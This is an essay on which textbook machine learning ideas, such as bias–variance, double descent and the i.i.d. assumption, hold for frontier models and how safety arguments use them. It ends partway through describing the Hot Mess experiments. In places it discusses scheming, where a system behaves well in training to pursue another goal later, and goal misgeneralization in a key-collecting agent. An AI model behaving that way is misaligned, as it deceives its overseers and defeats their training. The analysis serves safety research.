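# Which Classical Machine Learning Intuitions Hold for Frontier AI Models, and Which Mislead Safety Arguments

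## Four textbook ideas about learning and the safety arguments that use them

In machine learning, a program gets its behavior from examples rather than from rules that a person writes. In the second half of the twentieth century, statisticians and computer scientists worked out when a rule that fits a limited set of examples will also work on new ones, and their results became the standard content of machine learning textbooks. Frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day (including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini series), also learn from examples, but at a scale those textbooks never covered. People who argue that such systems may become dangerous and people who argue that they will not both reason from the textbook theory, often without asking whether it describes these systems.

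### Parameters, loss and held-out data

A model, in this sense, is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. A straight line has two, a slope and an intercept. Large language models have billions. Training means changing the parameters so as to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs lie from the right ones. When the task is to fit a curve to points, the usual loss is the squared distance between curve and point. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the *T* tokens of the text:

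$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, and x with the subscript "<t" stands for everything before position *t*. The loss at a position is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred. The training program takes a small batch of examples, computes which small change to each parameter would lower the loss on them, makes those changes, and repeats this with the next batch.

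*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients of any deep learning system: the network's architecture, the data, the objective and the learning rule. Researchers can inspect all four, and can record every parameter and loss value during training. According to the paper, the obstacle to a theory is that the ingredients interact in ways that have so far been too complicated for anyone to predict the result from first principles.

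Low loss on the training examples proves little by itself, because a program that merely stored the examples would achieve it. Practitioners therefore also measure loss on a held-out test set, which is a set of examples kept out of training. This lets them estimate the generalization gap, the difference between a model's average loss on new data from the same source and its average loss on its training data. A model with a small gap can still be bad, since one that predicts badly everywhere has a gap near zero. The estimate is also limited to data from the same source, so a test set drawn from the same collection of web pages as the training data only measures performance on more web pages of that kind.

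### How developers build a frontier model

Most developers train a large language model in three stages, which differ enough that a claim about "training" can be true of one stage and false of another. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the usual sequence as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, and then alignment, often by reinforcement learning.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large and varied body of text, using the loss given above. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining on about 12 trillion tokens. The developers first trained on 10 trillion tokens of broad-coverage data. They then filtered the same corpus again at a much higher quality threshold and trained on another trillion tokens from what remained, so the model probably trained on some of the best text more than once. A last 0.9 trillion tokens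 taught it to handle longer inputs and added reasoning and agent data. The number of times a model trains on the same text therefore varies across its data, even within one stage. The data tables in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) list a separate number of epochs, or full passes, for each source, including zero for sources the developers left out.

Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and worked tasks uses the same form of objective as pretraining, but applies it only to the responses. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used 9.01 million examples containing 44.5 billion tokens. Masking out user messages, system instructions and tool output left 27 billion tokens that count toward the loss, a few thousandths of the number in a pretraining run like Solar Open 2's. Repeating data is more attractive when the dataset is smaller and more carefully chosen. *Nemotron-Cascade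 2* (2026) reports that its model performed best after about one and a half epochs of fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning uses a different kind of data, the model's own attempts at tasks that developers supply. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely, so the data changes as the model changes. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a second model that predicts what human judges would prefer. The vision-language model in *LoopVL* (2026) had 16.81 billion tokens of fine-tuning data, about 2,800 times the 6 million it had for reinforcement learning. But token counts are a poor guide to the size of the reinforcement learning stage, because a model can attempt the same task many times.

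The three-stage picture is also a simplification. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) fine-tuned separate expert models for mathematics, coding and other domains, applied reinforcement learning to each, and then trained one model to reproduce the experts' behavior.

Companies with closed models publish less. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes pretraining on a deduplicated mix of public web material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, followed by post-training and fine-tuning toward the values in a written constitution. The card's account of training data doesn't include token counts or the number of epochs. The figures on repetition therefore come from open models. Applying them to closed models is an inference, though the outline of the process is the same.

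### The four ideas, and what they led people to expect

Textbook theory starts from a simpler case, in which training on one finite dataset with one fixed objective produces one model. Four of its ideas recur in arguments about AI safety.

1. The bias–variance trade-off: as a model becomes more flexible, the error of its average prediction (averaged over many possible training sets) falls while the scatter of individual predictions around that average rises, so error on new data is lowest at some intermediate flexibility.
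2. Overfitting by large models: a model with enough parameters to fit the accidents of a finite training sample will fit them, and its loss on new data from the same source gets worse.
3. Guarantees that weaken with capacity: the more different labelings of data a class of models is able to fit, the less a low training error guarantees about new data.
4. Reliance on i.i.d. data: results on a test set carry over to later use when every example, in training, testing and use, is a separate draw from one fixed distribution.

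Around 2006, a student would have met the first two ideas in a curve-fitting exercise. The student takes ten points from a sine wave, adds a little random noise to each, and fits polynomials of increasing degree. A constant or a straight line is too stiff to follow the wave, while a cubic follows it well. A polynomial of degree nine has ten coefficients, one for each point, so it passes through all ten exactly and its training error is zero. But it swings wildly between the points, its largest coefficients are around a million, and its error on a hundred new points is far larger than the cubic's. The lesson was to match a model's flexibility to the amount of data, and a common rule of thumb was to have at least five or ten data points per parameter. By that rule, a network with more parameters than training examples looked like a mistake.

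Textbooks of the time were more careful than the rule of thumb. They warned that a parameter count may be the wrong measure of complexity, and they showed two ways to keep the degree-nine polynomial from overfitting, which were to fit it to a hundred points or to penalize large coefficients. They also taught that the Bayesian approach, which averages over all parameter settings weighted by their plausibility, has no difficulty when a model has more parameters than data points.

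Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, nonetheless finds a preference for intermediate complexity in the canonical textbook of the period, by Christopher Bishop (2006). Bishop reported that a Bayesian measure of model quality picks a polynomial of intermediate degree. Wilson argues that this result follows from an unfortunate prior assumption, which treats the coefficients of high and low powers alike. If Bishop had instead assumed that high powers matter less, the same measure could have favored a polynomial of arbitrarily high degree.

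Capacity theory led to a similar expectation for a different reason. Its guarantees bound the error on new data by the training error plus a penalty that grows with the capacity of the model class and shrinks with the number of examples. If a class is rich enough to fit any labeling at all, the penalty is too large for the guarantee to be useful, so the natural advice was to restrict the class. Simon and colleagues say that the classical theories give clean guarantees for simple models, but that neural networks generalize better than those theories can guarantee or explain. Wilson agrees about the best-known capacity measures but thinks nothing new is needed, because other frameworks, also decades old, account for the behavior of large networks. This includes double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as models grow. Both sides accept that large networks generalize well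 in practice, but they disagree about how much of the old theory failed.

The fourth idea, that examples are i.i.d., attracted less attention because it was usually assumed rather than argued for. If it holds, the probability of a dataset is the product of the probabilities of its examples, which makes much of the mathematics easy. It also justified the standard practice of setting aside some of the data, picking the model that does best on it, and expecting similar performance afterwards. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts breaks this assumption from the start, because every update changes the distribution of attempts.

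### Two rules that fit the same examples

None of the four ideas says which of several equally good fits a training process will choose. Suppose the training set has three cases: input 0 gives 0, input 1 gives 1, and input 2 gives 2. Two rules that fit are

- rule A: *y* = *x*
- rule B: *y* = *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)

The extra term in rule B is zero at each of the three training inputs, so both rules have zero training error. At input 3, rule A gives 3 and rule B gives 9. The training data give no reason to prefer either rule. A held-out test would not distinguish them either if its source only produces the inputs 0, 1 and 2.

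Training's inductive bias is whatever makes it settle on one such solution over others that fit equally well. It may be a strict limit, as when a modeler allows only straight lines and so excludes rule B in advance. It may also be a preference, such as the penalty Wilson describes on each coefficient, which grows with the power of *x* that the coefficient multiplies. Rule B written out is *x*³ − 3*x*² + 3*x*. If the penalty is the squared coefficient, times two for *x*, four for *x*² and eight for *x*³, the total is 2 for rule A and 18 + 36 + 8 = 62 for rule B. Training then favors A, but B remains available if later data fit B and not A. In Wilson's trials on three curve-fitting problems, a polynomial of degree fifteen with a penalty of this sort did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalized polynomial of the same degree, at every size of training set.

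In a neural network, the preference arises from the architecture, the starting values, the learning rule and the order of the data together. People can disagree about what it is because nobody writes it down in full.

### Safety arguments that borrow the ideas

One argument for expecting danger applies the two-rules problem to goals instead of curves. Training rewards behavior, and many goals would lead a capable system to behave well during training, but few of them are the goal its developers intended. If training picks more or less at random among the goals that fit, the system will probably end up with a bad one, perhaps even one that leads to scheming, in which a system behaves well in training to pursue something else later. Overfitting is a natural comparison, because a flexible learner can reach many solutions that match the training data, and most of them fail on other data.

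Another argument for risk concerns distribution shift, the difference between the situations in which a model is trained and tested and those it meets in use. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) argue that systems trained by today's methods could acquire unintended goals that persist beyond the situations covered in fine-tuning. They illustrate this with a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in a toy world where an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed a key for each. In training, boxes outnumbered keys, so collecting every key worked well, and the rules "open boxes" and "collect keys" led to much the same behavior. In testing, keys outnumbered boxes, and the agent kept skillfully collecting keys it could not use. Ngo and colleagues present their larger conclusion as informal analysis of systems that did not yet exist,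 and for simplicity they assume that training ends before deployment begins.

One reassuring argument is based on imitation in pretraining. If a model predicts human text well, including held-out text, it has learned to produce what people would produce, so its behavior should stay close to human behavior. This argument depends on the fourth idea, because the held-out result has to carry over to the situations in which people use the model.

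Another reassuring argument is that learned systems only interpolate, meaning that they fill in between their training examples, as a fitted curve does between its points, and become unreliable beyond them. Such a system could fail in unfamiliar situations, but it could hardly plan and competently carry out something unlike anything in its training data, such as seizing power. In both this argument and the one from distribution shift, trouble comes when the i.i.d. assumption fails, but the kind of failure differs. Ngo and colleagues call the two kinds capability misgeneralization, in which the system acts incompetently in new situations, and goal misgeneralization, in which it competently pursues the wrong goal.

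### Three questions for each idea

We should first ask whether a textbook idea is a theorem and, if so, what it assumes. For example, the division of expected squared error into bias, variance and noise is an exact identity, but the claim that variance must rise as bias falls is an observation about certain kinds of model.

The next question is whether the idea describes how developers train frontier models. The degree-nine polynomial predicts new points poorly because it fits its ten noisy points perfectly. Whether a language model has a similar problem depends on how closely it fits its data and how many times developers train it on the same data, and the answer may differ between pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

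It also matters whether the safety argument depends on the textbook idea. An author who compares a bad goal to an overfitted curve may only be illustrating a point that rests on other grounds, in which case evidence about overfitting doesn't affect the argument. That evidence does matter if the author gives overfitting as the reason to expect the bad goal.

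## Model size, test error and the bias–variance trade-off

A short derivation shows why expected squared error always splits into bias, variance and noise, and why this split does not imply a trade-off between bias and variance.

### The decomposition of squared error

Suppose every outcome is *y* = *f*(*x*) + ε, where *f* is the true relationship and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Training on a random dataset *D* gives a model whose prediction at *x* is f̂ with the subscript *D*. A different dataset would have given a different prediction, and f̄ stands for the average prediction over all the datasets that might have come up. The error on a new outcome then has three parts:

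$$y-\hat f_D(x)=\varepsilon+\big(f(x)-\bar f(x)\big)+\big(\bar f(x)-\hat f_D(x)\big)$$

Now square both sides and take the average. The middle part is a constant. The first and last parts each average to zero, and they are independent because the noise in a new outcome has no connection with the training data. Every cross term therefore vanishes:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f_D(x))^2\big]=\underbrace{\big(f(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f_D(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}$$

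The algebra is the same if we hold the training inputs fixed and average only over the noise in their outcomes. It depends on squared error, and the logarithmic loss used for language models does not split in this form. The derivation does not involve the number of parameters, so the identity does not determine how bias or variance changes as that number grows.

Ensembles are a simple counterexample to the trade-off. Suppose *m* models have the same average prediction and vary around it independently, each with variance *v*. Averaging their outputs leaves the bias unchanged and reduces the variance to *v*/*m*, although the combined model has *m* times as many parameters. Models that share training data are not independent, so the variance still falls, but by less. Wilson calls "trade-off" a misnomer because ensembles and suitably penalized polynomials can have both low bias and low variance.

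### Least squares with 100 examples

For linear regression, we can compute both terms exactly. Suppose there are *n* = 100 training examples with *d* features, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. These features are called "isotropic" because no direction is special. The outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance 1, and the squares of the *d* true coefficients add up to 1. The model estimates all *d* coefficients.

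With fewer than 100 features, one set of coefficients minimizes the training error. With more than 100, infinitely many sets fit the data perfectly, and we take the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, called the minimum-norm solution. Plain gradient descent also reaches this solution if it starts from zero, as *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows in a short proof. Each update adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the coefficients, so the coefficients stay in the space those inputs span, and the minimum-norm solution is the only perfect fit in that space.

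Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derive the expected error for any finite *n* and *d*. Leaving out the unavoidable noise, the terms in this example are

- for *d* ≤ 98: squared bias 0, variance *d*/(*n* − *d* − 1)
- for *d* ≥ 102: squared bias 1 − *n*/*d*, variance *n*/(*d* − *n* − 1)

and between these ranges the expected error is infinite. (Bias here is the error of the average prediction over fresh noise at given training inputs.)

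| Features *d* | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| 110 | 0.09 | 11.1 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.01 |

Test error rises steeply as *d* approaches 100, the interpolation threshold, and then falls again. Beyond the threshold, adding parameters raises bias and lowers variance, the reverse of the textbook pattern.

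The peak arises because at *d* = 100 only one set of coefficients fits the data. In any sample, some combinations of features happen to vary very little, and fitting the noise exactly requires huge coefficients along those combinations. Predictions are then far off for new inputs that vary normally along them. With 1,000 features, many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, and the smallest of them, the minimum-norm solution, spreads the noise thinly over all the coefficients. Bias grows past *d* = 100 because the training inputs span only 100 of the *d* dimensions and the minimum-norm solution is zero outside them. On average it can recover only a share *n*/*d* of the squared length of the true coefficients, so it misses nine tenths at *d* = 1,000.

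In this example, despite the second descent, every model past the threshold does worse than one that ignores the data and always predicts zero. Predicting zero gives an error of exactly 1 beyond the noise. Above the threshold the sum in the table is 1 − *n*/*d* + *n*/(*d* − *n* − 1), which always exceeds 1 because *d* − *n* − 1 is smaller than *d*. The model with ten features has an error of 0.11. Hastie and colleagues obtain the same result in the large-sample limit whenever the signal is no stronger than the noise. If the signal is five times as strong as the noise, large models do better than predicting zero once *d* exceeds 1.25*n*, and they do best at about 1.8*n*, but the lowest error still occurs at a model size below the threshold.

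In these rows, however, the problem changes along with the model, because the signal is always spread over exactly *d* coefficients. Someone choosing a model size faces one fixed problem. Belkin, Hsu and Xu study that case with 100 relevant features, 40 examples and a signal 25 times as strong as the noise, and vary how many of the features the model uses. If it takes features at random, the expected error, now including noise, is 1.04 with none of them, rises to infinity around 40, and drops to 0.67 with all 100, so the largest model is best. They also consider a modeler who knows which features matter most and adds those first. If the squared coefficient of the *j*th feature falls off as 1/*j*², their formula gives an error of about 0.12 with the best 14 features, while the full model stays at 0.67. Large models do best in this setting when there are many weakly informative features and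 nobody knows how to rank them.

Larger models also have lower test error when the features are redundant. Hastie and colleagues analyze a case in which every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables. Each additional feature gives the model more information about those variables, and for natural parameter choices the error falls steadily past the threshold and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. They regard this as qualitatively closer to what people observe in neural networks. But the mathematical link between linear models and neural networks applies only when training barely changes the weights, whereas practical networks learn their own features.

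### Double descent from 1989 to 2019

Researchers observed this curve long before it was named double descent. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites earlier work in physics and pattern recognition: Vallet and colleagues (1989) on learning Boolean functions with the pseudo-inverse (the matrix operation that yields the minimum-norm fit), Opper and colleagues (1990) on perceptrons, and Duin (2000) on classifiers with many features and few training examples.

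Belkin, Hsu and colleagues introduced the term in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). They wanted to explain why practitioners succeeded with networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, when a leading textbook warned that such models typically predict poorly. Their cleanest experiment used a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer, so that training amounts to least squares. They fitted it to 10,000 images of handwritten digits, using increasing numbers of random features. Test error followed the classical U shape up to 10,000 features, where the classifier had no predictive ability, and then fell below the bottom of the U. It was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features.

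They attribute the second descent to inductive bias. A larger class of functions contains smoother ones that still pass through every data point, and a procedure that selects for small coefficients will find them. In a one-dimensional example with ten points, the scaled coefficient norm was about 695 for the fit with 40 random features and about 159 for the fit with 4,000, and the second curve was visibly smoother. This explanation holds only if smooth functions suit the data, as they did for the images, speech and text they tried.

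Belkin and colleagues also trained all the weights of two-layer networks on 4,000 digit images for up to 6,000 epochs. With ten classes, the threshold was 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. Below the threshold, they started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one to make sure training error fell as the networks got larger. Without this step, the results were noisier, but the curve had the same shape.

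Belkin and colleagues' evidence from random forests, which average many decision trees, is weaker. They first enlarged a single tree until it fitted the data, and then added more trees. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, reports earlier joint work on the trees, boosting and linear regressions of the 2018 paper. It showed that the second descent starts exactly where the method of adding parameters changes, such as from enlarging a tree to adding trees. When Curth and colleagues plotted error against the number of parameters that a model effectively uses on new inputs, the curves became U-shaped again.

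Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the effect in architectures closer to practice, including convolutional networks and transformers. In one set of experiments, they trained image classifiers for up to 4,000 epochs on the CIFAR-10 photo collection after making 15% of the training labels wrong. Lafon and Thomas (2021) reproduce these experiments in their tutorial, *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*. *Deep Double Descent* replaces the parameter count with "effective model complexity", the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches roughly zero training error. This depends on model size, training length and any regularization, so changing any of them can move a model across the threshold. Test error could fall, rise and fall again within a single training run.

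More data could also worsen test performance, because a larger dataset takes a larger model to fit, which shifts the peak towards larger models. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, training on 4.5 times as many samples made test performance worse for intermediate-size transformers on a translation task. The summary adds that the peak is most prominent with artificial label noise and is otherwise smaller and easy to miss. The general hypothesis is informal. It predicts that test error falls as complexity increases when the effective complexity is "sufficiently" far from the number of examples, but it does not define "sufficiently", and near the threshold it allows error to rise or fall.

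The degree-nine polynomial in the classroom exercise has ten coefficients and ten points to fit, which puts it exactly at the threshold, where test error peaks. *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019), a Windows on Theory post by one of the Nakkiran study's co-authors, fits a polynomial of degree 1,000 by gradient descent. That polynomial also passes through every training point but stays close to the true curve.

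### When a perfect fit to noise does little harm

In the least-squares table, the test error falls again, but no model both fits the noise and predicts well. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows that the minimum-norm solution can reproduce every noisy outcome and still predict almost as well as possible only when the number of directions in parameter space that are unimportant for prediction is much larger than the number of examples.

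For example, suppose there are again 100 examples with a noise variance of 1. Five features have variance 1 and carry the whole signal, again with squared coefficients that sum to 1, and another 10,000 irrelevant features have variance 0.001 each. The minimum-norm fit matches all 100 outcomes exactly. It spreads most of the noise across the irrelevant features, whose small contributions mostly cancel out on a new input. The irrelevant features also act like a mild penalty, shrinking the useful coefficients by about 9%. The error beyond the noise is roughly 0.06, of which 0.04 comes from noise in the five useful coefficients and 0.01 each from the irrelevant features and the shrinkage. If the same number of features were all equally strong, this error would be about 1.

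What matters is therefore how the variance is distributed over directions. Bartlett and colleagues express this with two "effective ranks" of the data covariance. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the weak directions in descending order, the ranks are

$$r=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\lambda_1},\qquad R=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

*Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) points out that the first is a truncated form of a standard measure. Both equal 10,000 in the example because all the weak directions have the same variance. If a few weak directions dominated, both numbers would be small and the noise could not be absorbed harmlessly. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) states sufficient conditions in a similar form, where the strong part has a small rank relative to *n* and the weak part has a large effective dimension.

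Bartlett and colleagues show that in infinitely many dimensions only a narrow range of data distributions satisfies these conditions, but the range is much wider when the number of dimensions is finite and grows faster than the sample size. Their theorem proves that linear regression can fit noise without ruining its predictions, but it does not establish that any particular neural network does the same.

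The name "benign overfitting" has also caused some confusion. Overfitting cannot be benign if it means a fit that makes predictions worse, so Curth prefers "benign interpolation". Models that interpolate benignly can be "spiked-smooth", a term she takes from Wyner and colleagues. They have a sharp spike at each training point, where they reproduce the label, and vary gently everywhere else.

### Effective dimensionality and the penalized polynomial

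If raw parameter counts mislead, it would help to have a better measure of a model's complexity. One candidate is effective dimensionality, which Wilson defines for a matrix with eigenvalues λᵢ and a positive constant α as

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}$$

An eigenvalue far above α adds almost 1 to the sum, and one far below it adds almost nothing. With α = 1, two eigenvalues of 100 and fifty of 0.01 give a sum of about 2.5. For a neural network, the matrix contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. A large eigenvalue corresponds to a direction in which a small change would noticeably raise the loss, so the sum is roughly the number of parameters that the data have determined.

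Wilson plots this quantity for an image-recognition network of increasing width and for a linear model with weakly informative features. In both, it rises up to the threshold and then falls, tracking the second descent in test error. He argues that in larger models, solutions with many flat directions take up a growing share of the parameter settings that fit the training data, so training is more likely to find one. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) shows a similar pattern with a different measure, the effective number of parameters, computed separately for training and test inputs. Past the threshold, this number keeps rising for training inputs but declines for test inputs.

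Effective dimensionality alone does not guarantee anything about performance on new data. Rewriting the same function with differently scaled parameters also changes its effective dimensionality, so it is easy to construct flat solutions that generalize no better than sharp ones. The measure is useful for comparing models that fit the data about equally well, but of little use for judging a model that doesn't fit.

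Wilson's penalized polynomial makes the same point without a neural network. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(w)=-\log p(y\mid f_w)+\sum_j\gamma^{\,j}w_j^2,\qquad \gamma>1$$

where *w* with the subscript *j* is the coefficient of the *j*th power of *x*. High powers again cost more, so training uses them only for what low powers can't fit. If the first term assumes that the noise is very small, the model has to match the data closely, whatever they are. Wilson fits a polynomial of degree 150 this way. It describes both a simple and a more complicated pattern reasonably well, and it can also fit pure noise perfectly. The 151 coefficients do little harm because the penalty has already ranked them, much as the knowledgeable modeler ranked features in the least-squares case. This ranking is an assumption about the world, and it would hurt if the true relationship consisted mainly of one very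 high power.

### Errors at the training inputs and at new ones

According to Curth, the apparent conflict with the textbooks arises partly because many textbook intuitions came from statisticians' work on "fixed designs", in which the test inputs are the same as the training inputs and only the noisy outcomes are new. For example, an agronomist might want to predict next year's yield on the same plots with the same fertilizer. Machine learning usually tests models on new inputs as well.

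A second descent is impossible at fixed inputs, where a model is tested on new outcomes at its training inputs. Every model that fits the training data perfectly predicts the training outcome at each of these inputs, so its bias there is zero and its variance is σ². Adding the noise in the new outcome gives an expected error of 2σ², whatever the model's size or training method. Error at fixed inputs therefore stays flat past the interpolation threshold, and interpolation can't be benign there unless there is no noise. Curth confirms this with a linear regression on 100 examples, in which only the error at new inputs shows a second descent.

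The textbook bias–variance trade-off can fail at new inputs, even for small, simple methods. A nearest-neighbor predictor averages the outcomes of the *k* training examples closest to the input, and it is most flexible at *k* = 1. The trade-off holds at a training input because the nearest neighbor is the example itself, so the bias is zero at *k* = 1 and grows with *k*, while the variance is σ²/*k*. At a new input, even the nearest neighbor lies some distance away, and averaging several neighbors on different sides may come closer to the truth. In Curth's simulation with 100 examples and five features, raising *k* from 1 to 10 reduced both bias and variance. Intermediate values of *k* were best even without noise.

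Part of the direct conflict between double descent and the trade-off disappears because the two describe different kinds of error. The textbooks are still partly misleading. The degree-nine polynomial fails on new points, so students learned a lesson about new inputs that is true of that polynomial but not of all larger models. Curth also warns that fixed-input reasoning still matters where the same inputs recur in use, for example when a survey records age only in broad bands, so many different people have identical inputs.

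### How regularization removes the peak

Regularization is any technique that discourages extreme solutions, such as a penalty on large coefficients or early stopping, which ends training when error on held-out data no longer improves. Belkin and colleagues already suspected that earlier researchers had missed the peak because of regularization. The peak is narrow, and early stopping keeps a network from reaching the perfect fit to the training data that produces it.

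*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that tuning the penalty can prevent double descent in simple cases of ridge regression. Ridge regression minimizes the training error plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients. With isotropic Gaussian features, the best λ is *d*σ² divided by the sum of squared true coefficients, where *d* is the number of features and σ² is the noise variance. With that λ, more data never increases the expected test error. Larger models also never do worse on a fixed problem, if each model sees a random projection of the inputs and uses its own best λ.

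In the example with 100 training examples, the best λ is *d*. A large-sample approximation to their formula puts the error beyond the noise at about 0.59 for 90 features, 0.62 for 100 and 0.64 for 110. The unpenalized fit gave 10, infinity and 11.2. The error still rises slowly with *d*, because the problem gets harder from row to row, but the peak is gone and the model always does better than predicting zero. The formula for λ uses quantities that nobody knows in advance, so in practice people choose the penalty by cross-validation, repeatedly holding out part of the data to test the fit. Hastie and colleagues prove that for ridge regression this does as well as the ideal choice in the large-sample limit.

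The theorem's result doesn't hold for all data. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues construct a non-Gaussian dataset with uneven noise on which more data can increase test error even with the best ridge penalty. In their experiments on convolutional networks, a tuned penalty did remove the peak, but the proof doesn't cover those networks. In the case with redundant features, Hastie and colleagues find that very large models do best with no penalty.

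Researchers still study double descent, for example in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) and *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026). Its relevance to frontier models is doubtful. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) call it an edge case that hardly arises in practice. They note that it generally does not appear in scaling studies, which compare the loss of language models of many sizes, and suggest ordinary regularization as a possible reason.

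The amount of data is probably another factor. Belkin and colleagues expected a classifier to need about one parameter for each combination of training example and output class before it could fit perfectly. For ImageNet, which has about a million images in a thousand classes, that means a billion parameters. Many networks for that dataset had fewer, and Belkin and colleagues considered the classical U-shaped part of the curve the better guide there. A compute-optimal language model trains on roughly 20 tokens per parameter and chooses each token from tens of thousands of possibilities, so by the same count it is far below the threshold, at least while most of its data are not repeated many times. The steady improvement of language models with size therefore looks more like the left side of the classical curve, where data are plentiful and a larger model mainly reduces bias, than like a second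 descent. Using double descent as evidence about frontier models in a safety argument would first require showing that the models' training crosses the threshold.

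## Bias and variance as a description of how AI systems fail

Safety researchers also use bias and variance to describe how AI systems fail. A system that makes the same mistake at every attempt may be pursuing the wrong goal, while one whose mistakes vary between attempts looks more like it is acting incoherently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) treat consistent failure as bias and varying failure as variance, and ask which will dominate as models become more capable. If it is variance, they expect AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a misaligned goal.

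### The 2023 survey

The idea comes from a blog post by one of the paper's co-authors, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He reasoned that pursuing only one well-defined goal is a severe restriction, which should be harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex.

He tested this with 15 people. Four of them listed 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked the entries by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence, which the instructions described as optimizing a single fixed utility function, having self-consistent goals, and not undermining oneself. Nobody ranked both qualities or knew the hypothesis. Entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, and this held among living creatures, AI models and organizations.

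These are the opinions of eleven people, and something can fit one of the three descriptions of coherence without fitting the others. Someone with many unrelated projects does not fit a single utility function but may carry out every project well. Inferring safety from the trend is also doubtful. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* pointed out that this inference needs a further premise, that an agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. Google may well be less coherent than when it had ten employees, yet it is far more powerful. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, suggests asking instead how much influence a system has on its environment.

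### Error-incoherence

*The Hot Mess of AI* adds measurements of models' errors to these opinions. For a set of questions numbered *i*, it defines

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i\text{variance}_i}{\sum_i\big(\text{squared bias}_i+\text{variance}_i\big)}$$

The result is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and 1 if all of its error is scatter.

The textbook decomposition averages over models trained on different datasets. Hägele and colleagues instead average over one trained model's repeated answers to the same question. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so one prompt can lead to many answers, and in some experiments the worked examples in the prompt vary too. Bias and variance therefore mean different things in the two settings. Suppose an unlucky training run produces a model that always lies about some subject, though most runs would not. The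 lying is mostly variance when averaged across training runs, but pure bias when averaged over that model's answers. The textbook claim that variance grows with flexibility is about differences between training runs, so it gives no reason to expect larger models to answer more erratically.

The measure is also relative, since it is variance as a share of total error. A model with a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20 has an error-incoherence of 0.5. A second model, with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.04, has a higher error-incoherence of 0.8, but its total error is an eighth of the first model's and its consistent error (squared bias) is a twentieth.

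For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly report results using the logarithmic loss. This loss splits into analogous bias and variance terms if the "average prediction" is the geometric mean of the predicted probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. They found similar patterns with the Brier score, a squared error on probabilities.

### The experiments

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. All of these reason in text before they answer. The work dates from summer 2025, so none of these models is close to the frontier now.

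| Task | What varied between samples | Error |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU: multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge | 10 sets of worked examples, with 3 answers for each | Loss relative to the correct option |
| SWE-bench Verified: 500 repairs to real software | 30 runs from the same prompt | Share of unit tests failed |
| Safety questions, for example about being shut down | 30 answers to the same prompt | Departure from the answer labeled as safe |
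| Imitating an optimizer | 4,096 starting points | Distance from the minimum |

They also asked the safety questions without answer options. Bias is undefined without a single target answer, so they measured only how far the answers spread in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together.

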